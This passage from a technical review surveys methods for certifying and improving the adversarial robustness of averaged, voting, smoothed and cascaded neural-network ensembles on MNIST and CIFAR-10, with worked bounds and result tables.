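Amir and colleagues verified whole ensembles that combine their members by averaging. For these ensembles, the mutual error scores are a heuristic, even with the full output condition and no timeouts. Robust accuracy rose after most of their improving swaps, but this is an experimental result about the networks they tested and doesn't follow from the drop in mutual errors.

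Other queries can prove that an average is robust. If the average scores a wrong label at least as high as the correct one, then at least one member must do so too. An average of raw scores is therefore robust in any ball where every member is correct at every point.

A weaker condition uses the averages of pairs. With the five members arranged in a circle, a verifier searches the ball for a point that the average of a neighbouring pair misclassifies. If all five queries are UNSAT, so is the query for the whole ensemble. This is because, at any point in the ball and for any wrong label u, each pair's average lead of the correct label over u is positive. Each member belongs to two pairs and counts for half in each, so the five pairs' leads add up to the sum of the five members' leads. That sum is therefore positive, and so is the ensemble's mean lead. These queries have the same number of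 ReLU nodes as the mutual error queries, but the proof requires all five to be UNSAT.

### Bounds from the average joint error of pairs

Research on majority votes for ordinary inputs also uses pairs. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves that a vote's error rate is at most four times the average joint error rate of its pairs. The average covers all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Five equally weighted members form 25 such pairs, and the five self-pairs contribute the members' own error rates.

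The proof is short. Let Z be the share of members that are wrong on a random input. The vote can fail only if Z is at least ½, which means that Z² is at least ¼. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level, so

P(vote wrong) ≤ P(Z² ≥ ¼) ≤ 4 × mean of Z².

Z² is the probability that two members picked at random, possibly the same one twice, are both wrong. Its mean is therefore the average joint error rate.

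Applying Markov's inequality to Z itself gives the older first-order bound, twice the members' average error rate, which ignores correlation. Another second-order bound, the C-bound, uses the variance of Z. If p is the average error rate and J the average joint error rate, the C-bound is

(J − p²) / (J − p + ¼), for p below ½.

Hsu and colleagues base Theorem C.7 on this inequality and write the variance in terms of the correlation between members. The table compares the bounds for five members that each err on 20% of inputs.

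| How the members err | J | Actual error rate of the vote | First-order bound | Four times J | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same inputs | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| Independently | 7.2% | 5.8% | 40% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Never together | 4% | 0% | 40% | 16% | 0% |

The C-bound is always at least as tight as four times J, but it is harder to use because its denominator contains both J and p, which an owner must estimate from data. The 2021 paper *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* calls estimating and optimising the C-bound in this form impractical.

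Masegosa and colleagues also give a version for joint error rates measured on a sample. For equal weights chosen in advance and n test inputs that played no part in training, the vote's error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4 × [Ĵ / (1 − λ/2) + ln(2√n / δ) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n)].

Here Ĵ is the measured joint error rate, and λ can be any number between 0 and 2. If Ĵ is 7.2%, δ is 5% and λ is chosen to minimize the bound, the bound is about 34% with 10,000 inputs and 71% with 200. A few hundred inputs may be enough to compare pairs, but they give a weak guarantee for new inputs.

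An owner can also use the bound to choose members, by finding the weights that minimise it. Masegosa and colleagues tried this on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Minimising the first-order bound put most of the weight on a few of the best trees and typically made the forest less accurate on new data, whereas minimising the second-order bound typically did not reduce accuracy. This supports using joint errors to choose members when no attacker is involved.

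### What changes when an attacker picks the input

All these bounds assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure the joint errors, but inputs that an attacker picks do not. Jonas and Evans make the same objection to diversity measures for ordinary ensembles, because those measures assume independent and identically distributed inputs.

Like Theorem C.7, the second-order bound holds for an attack only if the joint error rates describe that same attack. Mutual error scores avoid this limitation because they cover every point in the ball. Suppose an attacker always finds a point where the vote fails, if the ball contains one. Each such ball has at least three pairs with mutual errors, so for a five-member majority vote

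share of balls where the vote can fail ≤ (sum of the ten mutual error scores) / 3.

The table of MNIST ensembles uses this calculation. Like the second-order bound, it limits the vote's failure rate using the average rate of mutual errors across pairs, but it holds for any attack within the ball. For example, if every pair has mutual errors in 6% of balls, the vote can fail in at most 20% of balls, however fragile the members are individually.

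The bound applies to the balls that the verifier tested. Extending it to new images requires a random sample and an allowance for sampling error, and the agreement points are not a random sample.

### Gradients, margins and curvature

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, use the members' gradients to give conditions under which the combined margin stays positive when outputs are averaged. They are a different group from the DVERGE researchers.

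For each wrong label j, let m be the members' average lead of the correct label over j at the original image, and let g be the average of the gradients of these leads. Assume that the gradient of every score changes by at most βt when the input moves by a Euclidean distance t. If the ensemble classifies the image correctly, it is robust within distance r if, for every wrong label,

‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr.

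It can be robust within that distance only if, for every wrong label,

‖g‖ ≤ m/r + βr.

Both conditions come from a linear approximation. A move of length r against the gradient lowers the lead by about ‖g‖r. Curvature can change this by at most βr², because the lead is the difference of two scores and curvature changes each by at most βr²/2. The ensemble is robust if the lead stays positive even with the most harmful curvature, and it is not robust if this move makes the lead negative even with the most favourable curvature.

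Suppose five members classify inputs into two labels, each with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, and let β = 0.05. The average gradient has length 1 if the members' gradients are identical, and 1/√5, or about 0.45, if they are orthogonal to one another.

| Gradients | Proved robust up to | Proved not robust beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Orthogonal | 1.00 | 1.31 |

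With β = 0, the limits would be 0.5 and 1.12, which differ by the factor of √5 from the linear example. Curvature creates a gap between the two conditions that widens with distance, and within this gap neither condition determines whether the ensemble is robust.

The theorem by Yang and colleagues requires only that the average gradient be short compared with the average margin. Five identical members with short gradients meet this condition, so diversity is not necessary, although Yang and colleagues summarise the result by calling diverse gradients and large margins necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble. They acknowledge that shortening each member's gradient would also work, but they favour diversity because shorter gradients limit what a network can represent.

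Yang and colleagues also prove, under the same smoothness assumption and other conditions they call mild, that an ensemble can be more certifiably robust than a single member. Ordinary networks lack a useful value of β, so the theorem would certify a radius close to zero for them. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the networks with random noise first.

### When an average is stronger or weaker than its members

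A simpler bound uses only the members' Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast their scores can change. Tholeti and Kalyani (2022) show in *The robust way to stack and bag* that the constant of a weighted average is at most the weighted mean of its members' constants. This bound can't be lower than the smallest of those constants, and if they are all equal, averaging doesn't improve it. Minimising this bound alone would put all the weight on the smoothest member.

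The bound is pessimistic because it adds the lengths of gradients and ignores their directions. For example, two members with margins 1 + 2x and 1 − 2x each have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Their average margin is 1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the bound gives 2.

*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) keeps information about direction by replacing the Lipschitz constant with a set of gradients. For each wrong label j, let Sⱼ contain every gradient that the difference s(x, j) − s(x, c) has anywhere in the input space, and let rⱼ be the correct label's lead over j at the original image. A perturbation δ can raise the difference by at most the largest value of g·δ over all g in Sⱼ. The predicted label can't change if this maximum is below rⱼ for every j.

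One of their examples has a single input, x = 2, and two scores. Up to x = 3, they are

s₁ = 0.1x + 0.7 and s₂ = 0.3x + 0.1,

and beyond that point both slopes increase by 1. At x = 2 the first label leads by 0.2. The steepest slope of either score is 1.3, so a single Lipschitz constant for both certifies only changes of up to 0.2/(2 × 1.3) ≈ 0.08 in either direction. But the difference s₂ − s₁ has a slope of 0.2 everywhere. The method of Petrov and colleagues therefore certifies every decrease in x and every increase of less than 1, which is the whole region where the label stays the same.

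Petrov and colleagues apply this analysis to ensembles that average their members, and conclude that such an ensemble can certify every perturbation that any member certifies, and others besides. For example, suppose there are three labels, and a perturbation of size x leaves the correct label ahead of the wrong labels u and v by 1 − 2x and 1 in one member, and by 1 and 1 − 2x in the other. Each member fails when x reaches 0.5. In the average, the correct label leads both by 1 − x, so the ensemble is right until x reaches 1. Petrov and colleagues find that these gains shrink as the members become more robust.

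An ensemble can also fail to certify perturbations that every member certifies, and in the worst case it certifies none of them. Suppose there are two labels, and one member's margin is 1 + 0.1x while the other's is −1 + 0.1x. At x = 0, each member keeps its own label for any change in x smaller than 10. Their average margin is 0.1x, so the ensemble is tied at x = 0 and an arbitrarily small change can alter its answer.

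This worst case depends on members that disagree at the original image. Petrov and colleagues show that if all members predict the same label, as they do at agreement points, the ensemble's certificate covers every perturbation that all members certify. The ensemble can still be less robust than its best member. In the example with margins 0.5 + 3x₁ and 0.5 − x₁, both members are right at zero, but the average fails at x₁ = −1, where member 2 is right.

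Tholeti and Kalyani found examples of both outcomes on MNIST. They trained three fully connected networks and three convolutional ones, estimated each network's Lipschitz constant near the test images, and ran a multi-step white-box attack.

| Network | Fully connected: estimated constant | Fully connected: accuracy under attack | Convolutional: estimated constant | Convolutional: accuracy under attack |
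|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 24.2 | 12.8% | 13.5 | 28.8% |
| 4 layers | 18.6 | 45.7% | 4.6 | 79.5% |
| 5 layers | 12.5 | 48.4% | 2.5 | 87.4% |
| Average with equal weights | 18.3 | 50.3% | 6.4 | 78.8% |
| Average favouring smoother members | 14.2 | 52.9% | 3.9 | 86.5% |

The fully connected ensembles were more accurate under attack than their best member, although their estimated constants were higher. With convolutional networks, the equally weighted ensemble was almost 9 percentage points less accurate than its best member. Giving more weight to the smoother members closed most of this gap, but the ensemble still didn't outperform the five-layer network.

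## Other uses of robustness certificates in building ensembles

### Weighting members by certified margins

Tholeti and Kalyani gave smoother members more weight, based on estimated Lipschitz constants. In *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) instead set the weights using proven bounds on the members' margins, with an algorithm called RobBoost.

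RobBoost starts from linear lower bounds like those in RACoon. For member t and a wrong label j, an incomplete verifier computes a vector Lₜ and a number bₜ such that, for every perturbation δ in the ball, the correct label leads j by at least

Lₜ·δ + bₜ.

Under the maximum-change norm, this expression can fall no lower than bₜ − ε‖Lₜ‖₁, where ‖Lₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Lₜ. If this is positive for every wrong label, it certifies the member's answer throughout the ball. Now give each member a weight αₜ, with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. The bounds add up in the same way as the scores, so the ensemble's lead is at least

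Σ αₜbₜ − ε‖Σ αₜLₜ‖₁.

The ensemble gains when entries of different Lₜ cancel. Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 0.1, and both members have b = 0.25, with L₁ = (2, −1) and L₂ = (−1, 2). Each member's bound is 0.25 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.05, so neither is certified. With equal weights, the average of L₁ and L₂ is (0.5, 0.5), and the ensemble is certified with a bound of 0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.15.

Multiplying a network's scores by ten multiplies its bound by ten without making it more robust. Zhang and colleagues therefore first divide each member's scores by its average b over all training images and wrong labels. They then choose the weights that minimise

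Σ max(1 − M, 0), summed over all training images and wrong labels,

where M is the ensemble's bound. An image stops contributing once its bounds reach 1, so the weights depend on images that are not yet safely certified. The algorithm adjusts one weight at a time and rescales the others to keep the sum at 1. Two or three passes through the weights are usually enough.

To save time, they leave out training images that every member certifies and images that no member certifies. The first omission is harmless, because any weighted average keeps those certificates. The two-pixel example shows that an ensemble can improve on images where every member's bound is negative, contrary to their argument for the second omission. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this step removes 14% of the training images, possibly including those where cancellation would help most. It affects the choice of weights but not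 the validity of the certificates.

The experiments used 12 MNIST networks and 11 CIFAR-10 networks of various designs, all trained to be easy to certify. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that receive both a correct label and a certificate.

| Dataset and ε | Equal weights | RobBoost | Ensemble size, equal weights | Ensemble size, RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.4% | 95.5% | 9.1 MB | 5.3 MB |
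| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.3% | 87.4% | 9.1 MB | 7.4 MB |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 61.4% | 63.4% | 9.1 MB | 5.7 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.3% | 50.5% | 10.0 MB | 6.1 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.5% | 25.7% | 10.0 MB | 5.6 MB |

The ensembles shrank, so RobBoost evidently gave some networks zero weight. It therefore selects members as well as weighting them, using a bound for the whole ensemble instead of scores for pairs of networks.

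Much of the gain may come from dropping weak networks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained five networks of the same design, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best member had a certified accuracy of 57.0%, the equally weighted ensemble 56.1% and RobBoost 57.2%. On CIFAR-10, the five members were about equally robust, so the optimal weights were close to equal. RobBoost and the equally weighted ensemble both reached 46.4%, compared with 45.3% for the best member.

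Training the members in sequence did better on MNIST. Each new network was trained to improve the certified margin of the existing ensemble. Five networks raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 60.2% to 65.4%, with most of the increase coming from the first two or three networks.

These certificates hold for the averaging ensemble against any attack within the ball, and the computation they require grows only in proportion to the number of members. But they are incomplete. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a gradient attack left the RobBoost ensemble with about 80% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between about 63% and 80%. The upper figure is also imprecise, because the attack seems to have been run on only 256 images, as suggested by the reported attack results all being multiples of 1/256.

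### Certifying a classifier by its votes under noise

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks because it doesn't analyse their layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the base classifier gives the winning label with probability p, where p is above ½, then the smoothed classifier keeps that label for all perturbations of Euclidean length less than

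R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The formula comes from a worst case. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise. This lowers the winning label's probability most when a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates that label from the others. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r < R.

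Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples. In their experiments, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, 2021) use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If this bound isn't above ½, the method gives no answer. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound on p is about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ.

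The guarantee thus covers only the smoothed classifier and has a small probability of being wrong. The base network may still be easy to fool when it runs once on an image without added noise.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.5 can change every value by about 0.027. A certificate at that radius therefore covers nearly all perturbations that change each value by at most 0.03. White-box attacks within that 0.03 limit reduced the eight-member DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 10.7%.

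### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

An ensemble can serve as the base classifier in randomized smoothing. For each noisy copy of the input, Horváth and colleagues average the members' logits and take the label with the highest average. The certificate needs no change, because the smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier.

Averaging makes the base classifier more consistent. Noise pushes each member's margin up and down, and if the members do not all move together, their average moves less. Suppose every member's margin has the same variance and any two members have correlation ζ. The variance of their mean contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k². Compared with a single member's variance, this gives a ratio of

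(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

As k grows, the ratio approaches ζ. With ζ = 0.5, ten members reduce the variance to 55% of a single member's, and fifty reduce it to 51%.

If there are two labels and the margin varies normally around a positive mean, the certified radius R is σ times the mean divided by the standard deviation. With ζ = 0.5, averaging ten members therefore raises R by 35%, and no number of members can raise it by more than 41%. If the mean margin is negative, averaging makes the wrong label more likely.

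For linear members with gradients of equal length, ζ is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so five orthogonal gradients give the same factor of √5 as before.

Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of ten ResNet110 networks that differed only in their random seeds, using σ = 0.5 and 500 CIFAR-10 test images. Each table cell gives the certified accuracy of the best single network, which they chose on separate images, and of the ensemble of ten.

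| Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 42.2 / 49.8% | 22.0 / 29.8% | 10.8 / 15.0% |
| Noisy images, with a reward for consistent answers | 48.8 / 49.4% | 36.0 / 38.6% | 22.4 / 26.2% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 46.0 / 45.8% | 37.2 / 38.8% | 28.0 / 30.4% |

The gain is largest for members trained with the simplest method. The other two methods already make each network more consistent under noise, which leaves less variance for averaging to remove. A difference of 0.2 percentage points corresponds to one image, so the results at radius 0.5 show no clear benefit for these two methods.

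Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. For smaller ResNet20 networks trained on noisy images, the average certified radius was 0.534 for one network, 0.615 for five and 0.630 for fifty. The variance formula predicts this pattern for correlated members.

Smoothing also takes longer with an ensemble. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took about 4 hours for one ResNet110 and 41 hours for an ensemble of ten. To save time when certifying a fixed radius, Horváth and colleagues start with 100 noisy copies and move on to larger samples only if the result is unclear. They use a stricter confidence level to allow for the repeated tests. They also skip the remaining members when the first five agree. Together, the two changes made certification 10 to 67 times faster, depending on the radius and the noise.

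For ensembles smaller than the full pool, they chose the members with the best individual results on separate images. They acknowledge that other combinations might be stronger but consider an exhaustive search infeasible. The variance formula suggests that a less computationally demanding search could use the correlation between members' margins under noise, which can be measured without a verifier.

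### Training for diversity under smoothing

Yang and colleagues, whose gradient and margin conditions appear in the previous section, found that with smoothing, ordinary ensembles did little better than a single network. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 21.9% for one network and 24.2% for an ensemble that averaged three.

Their diversity-regularized training (DRT) adds two terms to the training objective, one to push the members' gradients apart and one to enlarge the margins. Noise also helps satisfy the smoothness assumption behind their theorem, because averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise limits β to 2/σ².

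Yang and colleagues use the theorem only to guide training. Using it to certify an image would require an accurate estimate of the average gradient, and the number of samples needed grows with the number of pixel values. They instead combine the members' outputs on each noisy copy of the image and count the votes, so their certificates are ordinary smoothing certificates, which remain valid even if training fails to make the gradients diverse.

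With three members, DRT raised certified accuracy from 24.2% to 30.3% at radius 1.5 and from 16.0% to 20.3% at radius 2.0. Diversity may not explain all of the improvement, since larger margins would also help a single network. Horváth and colleagues reached 30.4% at radius 1.5 with ten adversarially trained members and no diversity term. Their ensemble was larger and their single-network baseline was stronger, so the two results do not show which method is better.

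A more recent method instead varies the training noise between members. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train five networks on noisy images, with each network's noise level drawn at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times a base level. The networks learn from another network's softened probabilities instead of hard labels. At test time, the ensemble either weights each member by its certified accuracy on validation images or takes the geometric median of the members' probabilities. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all five outputs, so a single extreme member has little influence on it.

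The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0. SWEEN is an earlier method, from 2020, that optimises the members' weights.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 23% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| CEAR, weighted, same noise level for all | 26% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| CEAR, weighted, varied noise levels | 30% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
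| CEAR, geometric median, varied noise levels | 29% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

Varying the noise accounts for nearly all of the weighted version's advantage over SWEEN here. At lower noise and small radii, the geometric median without varied noise usually did best. With σ = 0.25, it reached 51% at radius 0.5, while SWEEN reached 46%.

Sadig and colleagues compared CEAR only with SWEEN and a single smoothed network. CEAR's best result at radius 1.5 was 15%, half of what DRT and the ten-member ensemble achieved. Its single-network baseline was also much weaker, so this difference reflects how the members were trained as well as how the methods combine them.

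At least one published number must also be wrong. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

### Cascades of certified members

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no member can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last member's answer without a certificate. Cascading is meant to increase certified accuracy by requiring only one member to certify its answer for each image. But Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is true.

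Suppose the input is a single number x, the true label is "0" and the ball has radius 1. Member 1 outputs "0" when x is at most −0.5 and "6" otherwise. Member 2 outputs "0" when x is below 1.5 and "6" otherwise.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | "6", no certificate | "0", certified | "0", certified |
| x = 0.8 | "6", certified | "0", no certificate | "6", certified |

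At x = 0, member 1 is only 0.5 from its boundary and can't certify its answer, so the cascade returns member 2's certified "0". At x = 0.8, member 1 is 1.3 from its boundary and certifies "6", so the cascade returns "6". The attacker has changed the cascade's answer with a move of 0.8, although the cascade certified "0" for moves of up to 1. This can happen because member 2's certificate guarantees only that member 2's own answer will stay the same, and the cascade can still switch to another member's answer.

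In this attack, member 1 must already be wrong on the unaltered input, because its certificate at x = 0.8 also covers x = 0, so the member gives the same label at both points. A cascade can also fail when every member is right on the unaltered input. If the attacker finds a point where no member can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last member's answer, which may be wrong.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that uses both routes and tested it on published cascades of two to seven networks. The table shows some of their results for the maximum-change norm. The last column is the share of test images the cascade still classified correctly under attack.

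| Dataset, network size and ε | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, 0.1 | 95.6% | 96.3% | 13.3% |
| MNIST, large, 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, large, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large, 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 17.2% |

Across Mangal and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded on between 3% and 89% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and claimed to certify. They state that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but their results show this in only seven of 15 cases, all seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy under attack was above its best member's certified accuracy in every case, though a stronger attack might change that.

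They also propose a vote with a sound certificate. The vote is certified if, on the unaltered image, the winning label has more certified votes than any other single label's certified votes plus the number of uncertified members. Certified members can't change their answers within the ball, so an attacker can at most move every uncertified vote to the strongest rival. Suppose three of seven members certify "0", one each certifies "6", "8" and "9", and one has no certificate. The label "0" has three votes and no rival can get more than two, so the result is safe without a certified majority.

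For such a vote, members need to be robust on overlapping sets of images. For example, three members might each be right and certified on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two members cover each of 75 images, the vote is certified on those 75. If all three cover the same 25 images and each covers another 25 alone, only 25 images have at least two certified members. In initial experiments, Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy this way on realistic datasets.

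### Discarding networks that disagree

The main examples in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, which selects networks for unfamiliar inputs by their disagreement, are control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or choosing how fast to send data over a network. Correct answers for these inputs may be unknown, so the method can't count errors. It has four steps:

1. Train several networks independently and define the new input domain, for example as a range for each input.
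2. For every pair, find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the domain. A verifier checks whether the difference can exceed a value α. If it can, try a larger α, and otherwise a smaller one.
3. Average each network's results over all its partners to get its disagreement score.
4. Discard the networks with the highest scores, recompute the rest, and repeat.

Because each query halves the interval, locating a difference between 0 and 10 to within 0.1 takes only about seven queries. An UNSAT result proves that two networks' outputs stay within α of each other throughout the domain, but not that either output is correct.

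The method assumes that networks that have learned the task will give similar answers and that the others will fail in different ways. If three networks output speeds of 2.0, 2.1 and 7.0, the third is the most likely to be wrong. The aim is to find networks that work well individually, so a wrong answer from one of them is a failure even if the others are right.

In an ensemble, the other members can outvote that answer. This is why the uniqueness score counts only errors that two members share. The two scores can rank the same pair in opposite ways:

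| At some input in the region | Disagreement score | Uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|
| One network right, the other wrong | Counts against both | No effect |
| Both wrong in the same way | No effect | Counts against both |
| Both wrong in different ways | Counts against both | Counts against both |

Computing the uniqueness score also requires the correct label, which agreement points supply. In a new domain without labels, a verifier can show that two networks differ but not which one is right.

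Selection by disagreement is therefore vulnerable to shared errors. If most networks in a pool shared a mistake, as many of the coding agents' programs did, this method would keep those networks and discard the few that were right. It could also leave an ensemble of near-copies, which would be reliable only as long as their common behaviour was correct.

### Pruning by focal diversity

In *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023) prune ensembles without a verifier, selecting members by their errors on unaltered images. They take each member in turn as the focal model, collect images that it misclassifies, and measure how often the members fail together on those images. Averaging this measurement over all choices of focal model gives the ensemble's focal diversity.

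One of the measures they use is

1 − P₂/P₁,

where P₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen member is wrong on one of these images, and P₂ is the probability that two different randomly chosen members are both wrong. Suppose the focal model in an ensemble of three misclassifies 100 images. It is alone in its error on 60, one other member is also wrong on 30, and all three are wrong on 10. Then P₁ = 0.5 and P₂ = 0.2, so the score is 0.6. If all three were wrong on every image, the score would be 0.

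Selecting members by focal diversity can favour fragile ones whose errors rarely coincide, as can selecting them by the ratio of mutual errors to individual weaknesses. An owner must therefore still consider accuracy.

The pruning starts with small ensembles and discards those with low focal diversity, along with every larger ensemble that contains one of them. In a pool of ten networks, rejecting one pair eliminates 56 of the 252 possible ensembles of five. The method needs only one set of predictions from each network, whereas Amir and colleagues ran 54,000 pair queries on each dataset.

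Focal diversity gives no guarantee about perturbed images, because members that share no errors on clean images can still have mutual errors. No published study appears to test whether it would choose the same members as verification. The ten MNIST networks that Amir and colleagues released would allow a direct test. Each misclassifies roughly 350 of the 10,000 unaltered test images (about 3.5%), which is enough to rank all 252 ensembles by focal diversity. The existing pair results are enough to rank the same ensembles by mutual errors. A verifier could then measure the robust accuracy of the top ensembles in each ranking.
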